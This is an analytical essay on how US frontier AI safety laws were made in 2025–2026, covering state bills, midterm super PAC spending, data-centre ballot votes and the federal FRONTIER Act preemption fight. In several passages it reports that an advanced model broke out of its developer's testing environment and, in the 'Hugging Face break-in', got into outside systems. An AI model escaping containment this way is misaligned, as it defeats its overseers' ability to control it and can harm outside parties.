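Trade associations opposed four of these bills and stopped one, so business influence is a poor explanation of which bills passed if it means that trade associations get their way. A looser version, in which only duties that most developers can tolerate will pass when developers disagree, fits the three laws better. It also explains why SB 1047 failed, since so many large companies opposed it.

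Public opinion doesn't easily explain why the same California governor vetoed a bill in 2024 and signed its successor in 2025. There is no sign that opinion changed enough between those years to account for the reversal, and the public had heard more about the bill that failed. Voters could still be the reason that legislators kept introducing these bills.

Governors appear to have been the most powerful individuals in these cases. Newsom stopped a California bill that legislators had passed by wide margins, and Hochul got New York's bill rewritten. This supports the elite explanation of which bills become law, but mostly in hindsight. Few people could have predicted from Newsom's advisers or stated principles that he would reject a bill covering the largest models and then sign one covering fewer developers. Pritzker's decision to sign the Illinois bill also differs less from the other governors'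 actions than it seems to, because OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill.

Business had more success with the laws' content. Legislators removed the shutdown duty, new liability, the bar on risky deployment and most of the potential fines, all of which developers or their associations had criticised. Audits are the clearest example. California and New York dropped them in 2025 amid industry opposition, and Illinois adopted them in 2026 with the backing of the two leading developers. By Cohen's reading, Anthropic had wanted audits to be optional in 2024, so the companies' position changed along with the law. Had they held the same position in all three states, Illinois would have been good evidence that something other than industry decides.

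The working group had limited influence. California protected AI whistleblowers, as the group advised, although the trade associations wanted to leave the subject to existing law. This comes fairly close to the kind of evidence that would support the elite explanation, because experts prevailed over industry on a technical point while few voters were paying attention. It isn't quite a clear case, because Anthropic supported the bill with those protections in it. Legislators didn't follow the group's advice on audits and company size, where they had other pressures to consider.

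There is almost no evidence that voters influenced the wording. Message tests suggest people care most about provisions like the protections for children in SB 3261, but SB 315 doesn't include those protections. Pollsters asked about SB 1047 as a whole, so legislators couldn't have learned from the polls whether voters wanted to keep the audits.

### Has anything passed without a developer's consent?

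At least one leading developer had supported or accepted each of the three states' frontier laws by the time the governor signed it. The three cases aren't independent, because New York and Illinois both borrowed from California. Sponsors also write bills with the companies' known objections in mind, so there is some agreement before anyone votes.

SB 1047 did not become law even though Musk endorsed it and Anthropic gave it qualified approval. Legislatures were also willing to pass bills without developers' acceptance. New York's passed the June version of RAISE when no leading developer had endorsed it, and California's passed SB 1047 over the objections of OpenAI and Google. If developers can effectively block bills, they do so through governors.

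Those who credit legislators with influence reply that developers came to support the laws only because they expected something stricter. Suppose a weak law would cost a developer $5 million and a strict one $100 million, and that if the developer refuses the weak law, either the strict one passes or nothing does. If the strict law then has more than a 5% chance of passing, its expected cost is above $5 million, so the developer has a financial reason to endorse the weak law even if it would prefer no law at all.

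Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Anthropic told California's legislators in 2025 that the choice was whether to regulate "thoughtfully today or reactively tomorrow". OpenAI accepted SB 53 only once it was likely to pass. In Illinois, OpenAI went from supporting a liability shield to supporting SB 315, an audit law, within weeks. The legislature was also considering SB 3261, which included liability for harm to children. OpenAI may have seen SB 315 as the better of two bad options, though it hasn't said so.

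Other explanations fit the same dates. Anthropic also argued that without SB 53, competition could push developers to cut back their safety programmes, and a company that believed this would want the law whatever else was likely to pass. A company's support for duties it already performs also needs little explanation. The technology had changed by 2026 as well. Representative Daniel Didech, who sponsored SB 315 in the House, pointed to Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had considered too dangerous to release to the public because of its hacking abilities. News like that could have moved legislators and developers in the same direction without either group pressuring the other.

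Fear of stricter rules is a weaker explanation for the companies' requests that October, when OpenAI asked California to require emergency shutdown mechanisms and Anthropic asked for court-ordered suspensions. Newsom had vetoed a shutdown requirement two years earlier, and no state had enacted one since. The companies may have wanted to shape the response to that summer's security incidents before somebody else did, but they were asking for more than any of the three states required.

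## What the public wants on AI, and what voters and campaign money did in 2026

Public opinion had little visible effect on the wording of the three state laws. The November 2026 midterms gave voters a more direct way to influence AI policy. The elections also gave AI investors and developers a chance to show legislators that taking a position on regulation could hurt their chances of reelection.

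### Support for rules

Republicans and Democrats are about equally likely to worry about AI. Blaze Media's *The divisive issue that could decide the midterms now has $200 million* (2026) cites a 2025 Pew survey in which about half of each party were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and only about 10% were more excited than concerned. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a March 2026 NBC News poll in which 57% of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits.

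For *California AI Compass*, the research group Diffusion and three partners, including the advocacy group TechEquity Collaborative, surveyed 1,400 Californians in April and May 2025. Seventy percent said strong laws were needed to force companies to make AI safe and secure because voluntary guidelines weren't enough. Only 18% would trust companies to innovate responsibly without government interference. Even among "Market Optimists", the 14% of Californians most enthusiastic about AI, more people favored strong laws than trusted companies, by 48% to 37%.

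By 2026 most legislators were instead choosing between a light law and a heavier one, or between state and federal rules. The California question also didn't mention any downside to regulation. Gallup asked about keeping rules even if development slowed, and a large majority still supported them.

Arguments against a particular bill can reduce support much more, as the rival polls on SB 1047 showed. In California, support rose from 81% to 86% for privacy protections and from 73% to 80% for civil rights protections after respondents received more information about them. But the "Hopeful Regulators", a group that favours strong laws by 70% to 24%, gave the industry's message an average score of 75% for how convincing it was. A well-funded campaign against a bill could presumably win some of them over.

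Two Ohio polls from October 2026 show how much answers about data centres can vary. Bowling Green State University found that 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centre construction (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Ohio Northern University found that 55% opposed data centres in their own communities and 57% supported legal restrictions and limits on their power use (FOX 2 Detroit, 2026, *How data centers lost in the midterm elections*). People who want to stop construction everywhere would presumably also want to stop it nearby, so the difference probably comes from the wording or the samples. Some respondents may also have seen a temporary ban as time to consider the issue.

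When Californians described the rules they wanted, they asked for privacy, bans on discrimination, protection for workers, and legislators independent of the industry. Existential risks concerned them but felt distant. Verasight found high support for specific frontier rules, but it was asking about proposals it had supplied. This suggests that voters would accept such rules but doesn't show that they are demanding them.

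### Where AI ranks

Blue Rose Research, the firm of the Democratic pollster David Shor, surveyed more than 6,000 people in 2026. Rogelberg reports that AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue but still ranked 29th of 39. Pew Research Center surveyed 3,554 adults in July for *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (2026). Economic issues came first when Pew asked registered voters, without offering a list, which one issue they most wanted their local congressional candidates to talk about.

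Senior congressional staff expected much the same. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a survey of these staff that spring, 93% put inflation and the cost of living among the three issues that would matter most to voters in November, while only 6% put AI and data centres there. In Arnold's theory, these guesses matter as much as voters' real opinions.

In NBC News's November exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, which seemed to prove the staff wrong. Lau and colleagues concluded that voters appeared to have given lawmakers a mandate on AI, but that it was unclear what Congress would do with it.

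The exit poll let voters rate every issue highly. Townhall's *President Trump's 2024 Coalition Just Crumbled. The Exit Poll Numbers Are Stunning* (2026) gives results from 79,668 respondents. Government corruption was called crucial or major by 90%, the cost of living by 89%, the Iran war by 74% and immigration enforcement by 73%, with AI last at 56%. These percentages add to 382, so the average voter called nearly four of the five issues crucial or major.

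AI ranks lower when voters have to choose among issues. In *The Receipts*, a report from the Democratic-aligned Navigator Research, Xu, Tang and Smedley (2026) asked 3,000 midterm voters to pick their five most important issues. Sixty percent chose inflation and the cost of living, and AI was not among the top six. In another exit poll, reported by CBS News (2026), voters who had to name a single issue most often chose the economy, followed by democracy.

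The 56% also combines the 23% of voters who said "crucial" with the 33% who said "major", according to Nazzaro and Frazin in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. Almost a quarter of the electorate is a lot for an issue that congressional staff had nearly dismissed. But the question asked about AI and data centres together, so the results don't distinguish voters who fear an uncontrollable model from those who are angry about their electricity bills.

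### Leading the Future and Public First

Even if few voters choose a candidate because of AI, a campaign group can make politicians care about AI by spending money on other subjects. Leading the Future, a super PAC launched in August 2025, copied this approach from the cryptocurrency industry. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) reports that it has received $125 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and that firm's founders. *'I got crushed'* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that $25 million of this came from the Brockmans and $100 million had ties to Andreessen Horowitz, which holds a large stake in OpenAI. OpenAI says it is independent of the super PAC, though its global policy chief reportedly helped conceive the group.

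Leading the Future says it opposes policies that "stifle innovation, enable China to gain global AI superiority", or make AI's benefits harder to deliver (Michigan Public, *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, 2026). It favours national standards. Its nonprofit arm, Build American AI, has urged Congress to adopt a White House framework that would override state AI laws (Common Dreams, *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered*, 2026).

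Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First a few months later to oppose it. Public First wants transparency requirements for frontier developers and opposes preemption of state laws, according to HR NEWS (2026). Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that its nonprofit, Public First Action, has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million himself.

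Anthropic stipulated that its money must not go toward elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). This restriction matters less than it seems to, because if Anthropic pays for a group's research and lobbying, the group can spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns. Filings that Koltai examined show that Public First Action passed about $24 million to three super PACs. Because Public First Action is a nonprofit, it doesn't have to name its donors.

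Each network has one arm for Democratic candidates and another for Republicans, and their ads often don't mention AI. Leading the Future funded an ad praising a Utah Democrat for fighting "MAGA", Trump's movement, and another calling a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Public First's super PACs also supported candidates of both parties in Texas, with ads that were friendly or hostile to Trump depending on the audience.

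The ads praise or attack candidates on subjects voters already care about, such as health care, rather than trying to change voters' minds about AI. danieleth explains in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape* that the aim is to show politicians what happens to those who help or oppose the donors. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs a technology trade group, described the same logic to Rogelberg. Legislators who push AI regulation without the industry's input should expect attacks from Leading the Future, and Public First wants them to expect its support.

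Most of the legislators this strategy influences will never see an ad against them. If a group can afford to attack five legislators, it can target every sponsor of a strict bill that has only five, but if the bill has 100 sponsors, each faces a 5% chance of being attacked. The threat is strongest against the first few sponsors and weakest against a large group that acts together.

Soon after Public First appeared, danieleth predicted that it could cancel out a richer opponent. He argued that the first ads for a little-known candidate do more than later ones, so the second $50 million buys less than the first. More importantly, a politician with large donors on both sides is free to side with the voters, most of whom want regulation. Spending by two rival networks would also draw attention to AI. He assumes that politicians would respond to this attention by taking the popular position, but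 they could also avoid the subject.

### The contest over Alex Bores

Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act in the state Assembly, was Leading the Future's first target when he ran for an open congressional seat in Manhattan. HR NEWS reports that Leading the Future's network spent about $8.2 million against him in the Democratic primary and that Public First's network spent about $13.2 million for him. Rogelberg puts support from all the pro-safety groups at $19 million.

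Bores lost on June 23, 2026, to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member. With 85% of votes counted, Lasher had 39.1% and Bores 35%. Governor Hochul, the retiring congressman Jerry Nadler and former mayor Michael Bloomberg had endorsed Lasher, and Bloomberg had funded another $10 million of support. Most observers had expected Lasher to win.

Bores would have won if just over 2% of voters had switched to him from Lasher, and a single race can't show whether the $8 million of attack ads had an effect that small. The ads may even have helped him, because he could present himself as the candidate whom AI billionaires feared. The race does show that an advantage of more than two to one in AI-related money wasn't enough to beat a candidate with the local party behind him.

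The result changed little about AI policy, so if Leading the Future wanted a friendlier vote in Congress, it gained little from its spending. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act without drawing the same attacks as Bores, WYSU (2026) reports. In his victory speech, Lasher said he wouldn't take his "cues" from either AI company and promised to pursue much the same regulation as Bores.

If the aim was to frighten other legislators, whether it worked depends on what they noticed. Bores said very powerful people had wanted to make an example of him, and he lost. But an ambitious state legislator could also notice that sponsoring a frontier AI law had attracted $19 million in campaign support.

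### Few dollars in close races

Both networks had good records in the primaries. Of the 28 candidates Leading the Future backed, 25 won, one lost and two had yet to face voters, according to an article reposted by the Office of Rep. Lieu. All of Public First's candidates won except Bores. These records are weak evidence of influence, because both networks mostly supported incumbents. If 26 candidates each had a 95% chance of winning without help, about 25 would be expected to win.

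Spending then slowed. Sledge analysed federal filings and found that the two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores, and that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. By October 26, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general elections and Public First had spent $1.1 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's findings.

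The 5% share for close races makes the retreat look more deliberate than it may have been. All general elections together received $8.5 million, about 14% of the total, so the share for close races could not have been higher than that. Leading the Future's choice of races is better evidence of a deliberate retreat. It still had $34 million, but only 31% of its general-election money went to competitive races, and the only one it spent on was in South Carolina, where it supported Senator Darline Graham.

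Rick Claypool of the watchdog Public Citizen thinks the companies underestimated how much the public despised data centres and AI. That hostility could explain why Leading the Future held back, but it less easily explains why Public First, whose position is more popular, spent even less. Voters may dislike AI money whatever it supports. In a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, about three-quarters said they would be less likely to back a candidate supported by an AI super PAC. However, a rival super PAC commissioned the poll, and few voters learn who paid for an ad.

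Both networks may also have decided that primaries were a better use of money, since turnout is lower and voters can't rely on party labels. Leading the Future's unspent millions could still influence the next Congress, because members know that another primary is less than two years away.

### The vote against data centres

The super PACs avoided talking about AI, but many candidates talked about data centres. On November 3, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres and supported restrictions in all but one, according to Trapnell. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026) reports that restrictions won support in 44 of 47 measures nationally, with two undecided. The counts differ because the measures ranged from outright bans and moratoriums to advisory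 questions.

WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) reports that Sunbury banned large data centres with 79% of the vote and Perry approved restrictions with 87%. Voters in Piqua approved a ban and removed three city commissioners who had supported a Meta data centre.

Some candidates for higher office also made data centres a main theme. Sherrod Brown, whom the cryptocurrency industry had helped defeat in 2024, returned to the Senate after calling his opponent "the face of data centers". In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott had promised to make the state the centre of AI development but announced a halt to new data centre permits as opposition grew. He still lost to Gina Hinojosa, who wanted a moratorium.

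Abbott's reversal is a good example of a politician responding to public opinion, but the number of votes the issue moved is harder to estimate. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* describes an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, in which opponents of local data centres preferred Democratic House candidates by 48% to 25%. The link remained after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. But some voters may have adopted their chosen candidate's view of data centres, and Democrats also benefited from anger about prices, corruption and the Iran war.

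The local results support the idea that voters can defeat an industry once an issue is prominent. Data centres meet Arnold's conditions unusually well, since residents can see the building, hear the cooling fans and read the electricity bill. But most of these voters decided a question directly, without the veto points that exist in Congress, so the results are a poor guide to what Congress will do.

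### Electricity bills and frontier safety

Voters who ban data centres aren't necessarily asking for AI models to be audited. When the same researchers asked respondents to explain in their own words why they opposed data centres, 28% mentioned environmental harm, 15% quality of life and 10% utility costs. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or its industry. Angela Huffman, who helped lead the campaign for a ban in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, told reporters that she didn't oppose AI in general.

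A short answer may not capture everything a person believes, and attitudes to AI and data centres are correlated. CBS News' exit poll, reported in *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), found that people who thought AI would do more harm than good opposed having a data centre nearby, while those who thought it would help society were more open to one. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres represented both voters' fear of losing their jobs to AI and rising energy prices.

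Even on his reading, people mostly fear for their jobs and bills, so the vote is weak evidence that they want frontier AI safety rules. An audit law wouldn't lower electricity bills. A ban on local construction would do little to stop a model from helping someone design a weapon, because the developer could train the same model in another state.

The election could still lead to frontier rules through the people who won. Abdul El-Sayed, who spoke out against data centres, won a Senate seat in Michigan. He also wants a ban on superintelligent AI and an independent AI safety agency, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's overview. Voters who chose him because of electricity prices also elected a senator who cares about severe risks. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, won a San Francisco House seat and proposes independently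 verified safety standards with fines for breaking them.

Alternatively, politicians could respond to anger about data centres by passing a law on data centres. Six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would have federal energy regulators protect consumers from the costs of data centres' power use. Senators had introduced the bill in September, before the election, but it gives them a way to show voters they have acted on AI without adding any duty for frontier developers.

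### How safety money can narrow the debate

Critics of super PACs usually worry that industry money will scare politicians away from regulation. In *The Flood*, Leicht argues that money from the safety side can also make politicians afraid to propose new ideas. His main example is a draft bill from Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. It combined federal versions of the strictest state frontier rules with preemption of many state AI laws.

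Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group connected to Public First, responded with ads against Trahan. The ads attacked preemption and linked it to school shootings, but didn't mention what the draft would do for safety. Leicht worries that they may discourage legislators from speaking up if they care about severe risks but disagree with the main safety groups on copyright, privacy or state laws.

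He accepts that the groups had reasons. They believed growing public concern would get them a better deal later, and their allies, including unions and child safety organisations, would never have traded state laws for narrow frontier rules. He also says he liked the draft and that it probably wouldn't have passed anyway. He names no legislator whom the ads frightened off, so his account explains how safety money could narrow the debate but gives less evidence that it did.

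The Nation (2026) objects from the left. In a North Carolina primary in March, the Democratic arm of Public First's network spent more than $1.6 million in the final week to help Representative Valerie Foushee against Nida Allam, who had promised to take on the AI lobby. Foushee won. Although the network wants more regulation, its money worked against the candidate who was more openly hostile to the companies. The network may have preferred Foushee for ordinary reasons, such as her seat on the House Democrats' AI commission, but a future challenger could reasonably conclude that attacking every AI company is risky.

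According to Leicht, the contest between the two networks has also led congressional leaders to encourage members not to take a position on AI. That is the opposite of what danieleth expected from money on both sides. Lasher's promises suggest that some candidates followed the voters, so both reactions probably occurred.

Leicht expects much more money for AI safety once employees of the leading developers get rich when their companies go public. He wants them to fund many separate groups, including conservative and pro-technology ones, so that politicians of every kind can support frontier rules without joining a single coalition. Defenders of the current strategy reply that Democrats will write any serious AI law and can't pass it if unions and child safety groups oppose it, so splitting the money would waste it. Leicht's plan would give politicians more positions to choose from, but wealthy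 donors would still decide which positions get funded.

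## The federal fight over preemption and the FRONTIER Act

The federal fight over frontier AI began 18 months before the November elections gave Democrats control of the next Congress, and at first it was about whether to override state laws. A company that dislikes those laws can argue against them in every state capital or try to get the federal government to override them.

### The moratorium

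In May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 to pass a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Budget bills need only a simple majority in the Senate, so the moratorium could pass without Democratic votes. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging senators to keep it. Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly opposed it as too blunt.

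Republicans did more than Anthropic to defeat the preemption provision. Seventeen Republican governors asked Congress to drop it. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene said she had voted for the bill without knowing the provision was in it. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who led the effort to pass the provision in the Senate, offered Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee a five-year version with exemptions for child safety and for performers' voices and likenesses. Blackburn accepted, but changed her mind a day later and joined Democrat Maria Cantwell in moving to strike the provision entirely. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike it on July 1.

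The opposition was smaller than that margin suggests. Once the deal with Blackburn had collapsed, supporters expected to lose and had little reason to vote for the moratorium publicly, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Republicans held 53 seats, so four defections were enough to defeat it. The senators and governors who broke with their party talked mostly about children, musicians and states' rights, and very little about catastrophic risk.

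### The president acts alone

Republican leaders next tried to put preemption into the annual defence bill and failed again, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Trump then tried to bypass Congress with an executive order on December 11, 2025. He told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and he made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, Broadband Breakfast reports. The technology industry welcomed the order, while Democrats and some MAGA Republicans opposed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

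A president can't repeal a state statute. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that same month, and Illinois's governor signed an audit law seven months later. But a federal lawsuit can still put pressure on a state. Colorado rewrote its broader AI law while the Justice Department was challenging it in court, although Governor Jared Polis had had doubts about the original since signing it.

### A trade that few people liked

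In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have barred states from regulating how companies develop AI models, but not how people use them. In return, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have had to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and undergo outside audits every six months. Both the ban and the requirements would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

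Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that two technology trade associations supported the draft. Consumer groups and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, objected to the preemption. The leaders of the House Democrats' AI commission said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Other industry groups also opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), the lawyer Charlie Bullock called it the best federal framework for frontier safety that anyone had yet proposed, but thought the preemption made it harmful on balance.

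### What the FRONTIER Act would do

Obernolte and Trahan split the draft into 11 bills and turned its safety provisions into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on July 23. Erin Houchin, a Republican cosponsor, pointed out that an advanced model had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

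The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. Each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | A public report on each new model; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in three years | A published safety plan; a yearly outside audit of whether the company follows it |
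| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development in three years | Continuing outside assessment of whether the safeguards are good enough, with a report at least every six months |

The last tier goes further than any state law. Illinois's auditors will check whether a company has followed its own plan, but under this tier, assessors licensed by the Commerce Department would also judge the plan itself. Their standard is loose, because a developer's safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If assessors calculated that risk by multiplying probability by damage, a model worth $50 billion to the economy could pass with a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, since the expected loss would be only $10 billion.

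Officials could raise the computing and spending thresholds but not lower them, so only Congress could extend the law to smaller models if they became dangerous.

The bill would also let the commerce secretary halt a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. A first order could last 45 days, and during that time a court could consider only constitutional objections to it. Later orders could last up to 90 days each and be renewed. Disobeying an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

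In return, developers would gain some protection, because an emergency order would become the only legal way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model over imminent catastrophic risk. The administration used export controls to stop Anthropic's Fable model in June. Under this bill, it would have needed an emergency order or a different justification.

Preemption is narrower here than in the June draft but has no expiry date. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports, which are the main duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws. States would keep their general liability law and rules protecting minors. They could apparently still protect whistleblowers or require emergency shutdown mechanisms, since neither is on the list of preempted subjects.

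Brad Carson, who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objected that preemption would take effect at once while the market for licensed assessors would take years to develop. The bill's deadlines support his objection, since published safety plans and yearly audits would not be due until a year after enactment, and the first six-monthly assessments would come later. The word "new" leaves it unclear whether the preemption clause covers existing state laws. If it does, developers could go up to a year with no legal duty to publish a safety plan.

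### September 2026

On September 12 Amodei published an essay urging slower AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI also said that the most powerful models needed regulation and independent tests before release. In an AP-NORC survey that month, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. Legislators could also cite a real incident, the Hugging Face break-in.

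House Speaker Mike Johnson said on September 13 that Congress couldn't rush AI legislation. The next day Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". The House had one working week left before its election break. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that 107 Democrats asked Johnson to cancel the break and hold a vote. Obernolte, a member of the House majority, hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December.

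Later that month Trump and six chief executives signed the voluntary White House accord instead. It relies mainly on internal and external auditors to assess safety, and it leaves room for later regulation. Amodei and Altman signed it alongside Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. These executives disagreed about regulation, so the accord could include only terms they would all accept.

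Trump's question is fair and has at least three possible answers. The executives may believe the danger is serious enough to accept regulation that hurts their businesses. They may have expected the regulation to do them little harm or even help them. Harrison Rolfes of the financial data firm PitchBook told the Associated Press that calls for caution reassure investors before the companies' stock market listings and build a "moat" against smaller rivals. Or they may not have expected any law to pass. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI over safety concerns, thought the talk was weakening the political will for action.

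### Anthropic's draft bill

That month, someone leaked to the press a draft bill that Anthropic had given to a few congressional offices. The draft was better evidence of what the company wanted than essays were. Even a private draft is an opening offer, but it shows which terms the company was prepared to see enacted.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said that Congress should override state safety laws only in exchange for a very strong federal standard. He also said that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any AI law that didn't limit regulation somewhere, and that a bill had to address their concerns to pass. The draft left child protection, whistleblower rules and court-made liability law to the states. The blogger thezvi replied that the draft did not set a very strong standard and judged it weaker overall than the FRONTIER Act. If he is right, Anthropic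 was offering to give up state rules for less than a bill already before Congress would provide.

They disagreed most about the power to stop a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could stop a model first and the developer could object afterwards, while under Anthropic's draft the department would have to persuade a judge first. Cimino wanted protection against abuse of such a large power, and Anthropic had reason to worry about abuse because one of its models had been stopped in June. thezvi argued that some AI disasters would be irreversible, so a delay in court could be fatal. He suspected Anthropic of protecting its business, though the clause would fit either motive.

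thezvi also complained that the Hugging Face break-in would have triggered nothing, because it fell short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. He seems right about the power to stop a model, but less so about reporting. By Cimino's account, the draft requires developers to report when a model breaks containment and gets into outside systems, which is what happened at Hugging Face. thezvi did welcome a provision that would let a court halt a model's use inside the company.

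Cimino promised to revise the draft so that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate developers' ability to shut a model down. Anthropic's request in October for court-ordered suspensions in California is consistent with that promise. This evidence suggests the company wanted binding rules, and more of them than a cynic would expect. But it also wanted preemption and a requirement that the Commerce Department go through a judge to act against it.

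### Did the industry lose?

The other companies and investors wanted different things. Huang told Trump that firms could choose their own pace. David Sacks and the investors behind Leading the Future opposed a slowdown or wanted one light national standard. Meta had put $65 million into the midterms but took back $25 million. thezvi read the refund as a sign that opponents of regulation were losing ground, but Meta may have decided that the money was having little effect.

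Most of the industry wanted some form of preemption, but Congress didn't provide it in the 2025 budget bill, the defence bill or the FRONTIER Act. Congress also imposed no binding federal duties, so those in the industry who wanted none got their way. Both outcomes came from Congress leaving federal law unchanged. That inaction can be cited as evidence that business decides, because no duties were imposed, or that it doesn't, because preemption failed.

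The September accord is harder to reconcile with the business explanation. The two leading developers asked for binding rules and most of the public supported them, but the accord was voluntary. Nvidia and the investors may have outweighed them, though nobody has shown that these opponents had more lobbyists or better arguments. The president did agree with the opponents, but an argument about who influences the president belongs to the elite explanation.

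The elite explanation fits this fight better, though it doesn't easily account for the administration's changes of mind. Bullock describes a remarkable shift in how senior officials talked about AI's dangers after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April. That summer the administration restricted two companies' models, but by September Trump was calling the danger a hoax. He may have objected less to controlling AI companies than to having a statute limit how he did it. The accord left his discretion intact, while the FRONTIER Act would have reduced it. This is an inference from the administration's actions, and Trump hasn't given it as his reason.

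### Parties, veto points and policy windows

A fourth explanation starts with who controls each stage of lawmaking. In *Pivotal Politics* (1998), the political scientist Keith Krehbiel ordered legislators and the president by their policy preferences and worked out whose vote was decisive at each stage.

Suppose the strictness of frontier rules runs from 0 to 10 and current policy is at 3. The median member of each chamber wants 7 and the president wants 2. The senator whose vote would complete a two-thirds majority wants 2.5. Everyone supports whichever option is closer to their own ideal. A bill at 5 passes both chambers, but the president vetoes it and the senator at 2.5 helps sustain the veto. A bill at 2 would please the president, but most members would vote it down. Policy stays at 3, even though most members want much stricter rules.

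Adding a second issue can break this deadlock. Republicans who care little for audits may accept them if Democrats accept preemption in return. This explains why Obernolte and Trahan kept the two together even though safety groups and unions hated the combination. Without preemption, the bill would have had little to offer the Republicans whose votes it needed.

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) adds an account of timing. Kingdon described three streams that run largely independently: problems that get officials' attention, proposals that specialists have worked out, and politics (the national mood, elections and changes of administration). When a crisis or an election lets an advocate bring the three together, a "policy window" opens, and it usually closes soon.

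In July 2026, Obernolte and Trahan were able to introduce their bill within two weeks of the Hugging Face break-in because they had published most of it in June. But the president and the Speaker both opposed moving quickly. Kingdon's account, in which a bill needs a problem, a proposal and favorable politics to come together, fits these months well. It would also fit almost any outcome, because a bill's failure can always be attributed to the absence of one of the three. Krehbiel's account is easier to test because he specifies in advance how many votes a bill needs and from whom.

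Party labels are a less reliable guide to a bill's fate than veto points, the points at which it can be blocked. Republicans defeated the moratorium, and Democrats led the criticism of Trahan's draft. In September the Republican Senate leader, John Thune, was working with Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar to revive an AI safety bill.

This mixture may not last. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied how Idaho, Colorado and Illinois passed early AI laws. Bills drew support from both parties while it was unclear which party the issue belonged to. Agreement became harder as lobbying grew more coordinated, proposals became stricter and AI became tied to existing partisan disputes. Only about 2% of the legislators they contacted responded, and the early laws covered particular uses of AI rather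 than frontier models. Still, the FRONTIER Act's narrow focus on catastrophic risk looks like an attempt to avoid those older disputes.

### After the election

The midterms partly tested the veto-point explanation, because they changed who would control Congress while the main companies' stated positions stayed much the same. On November 19 Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption", which would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in force. The revision would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, according to Lau and colleagues. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

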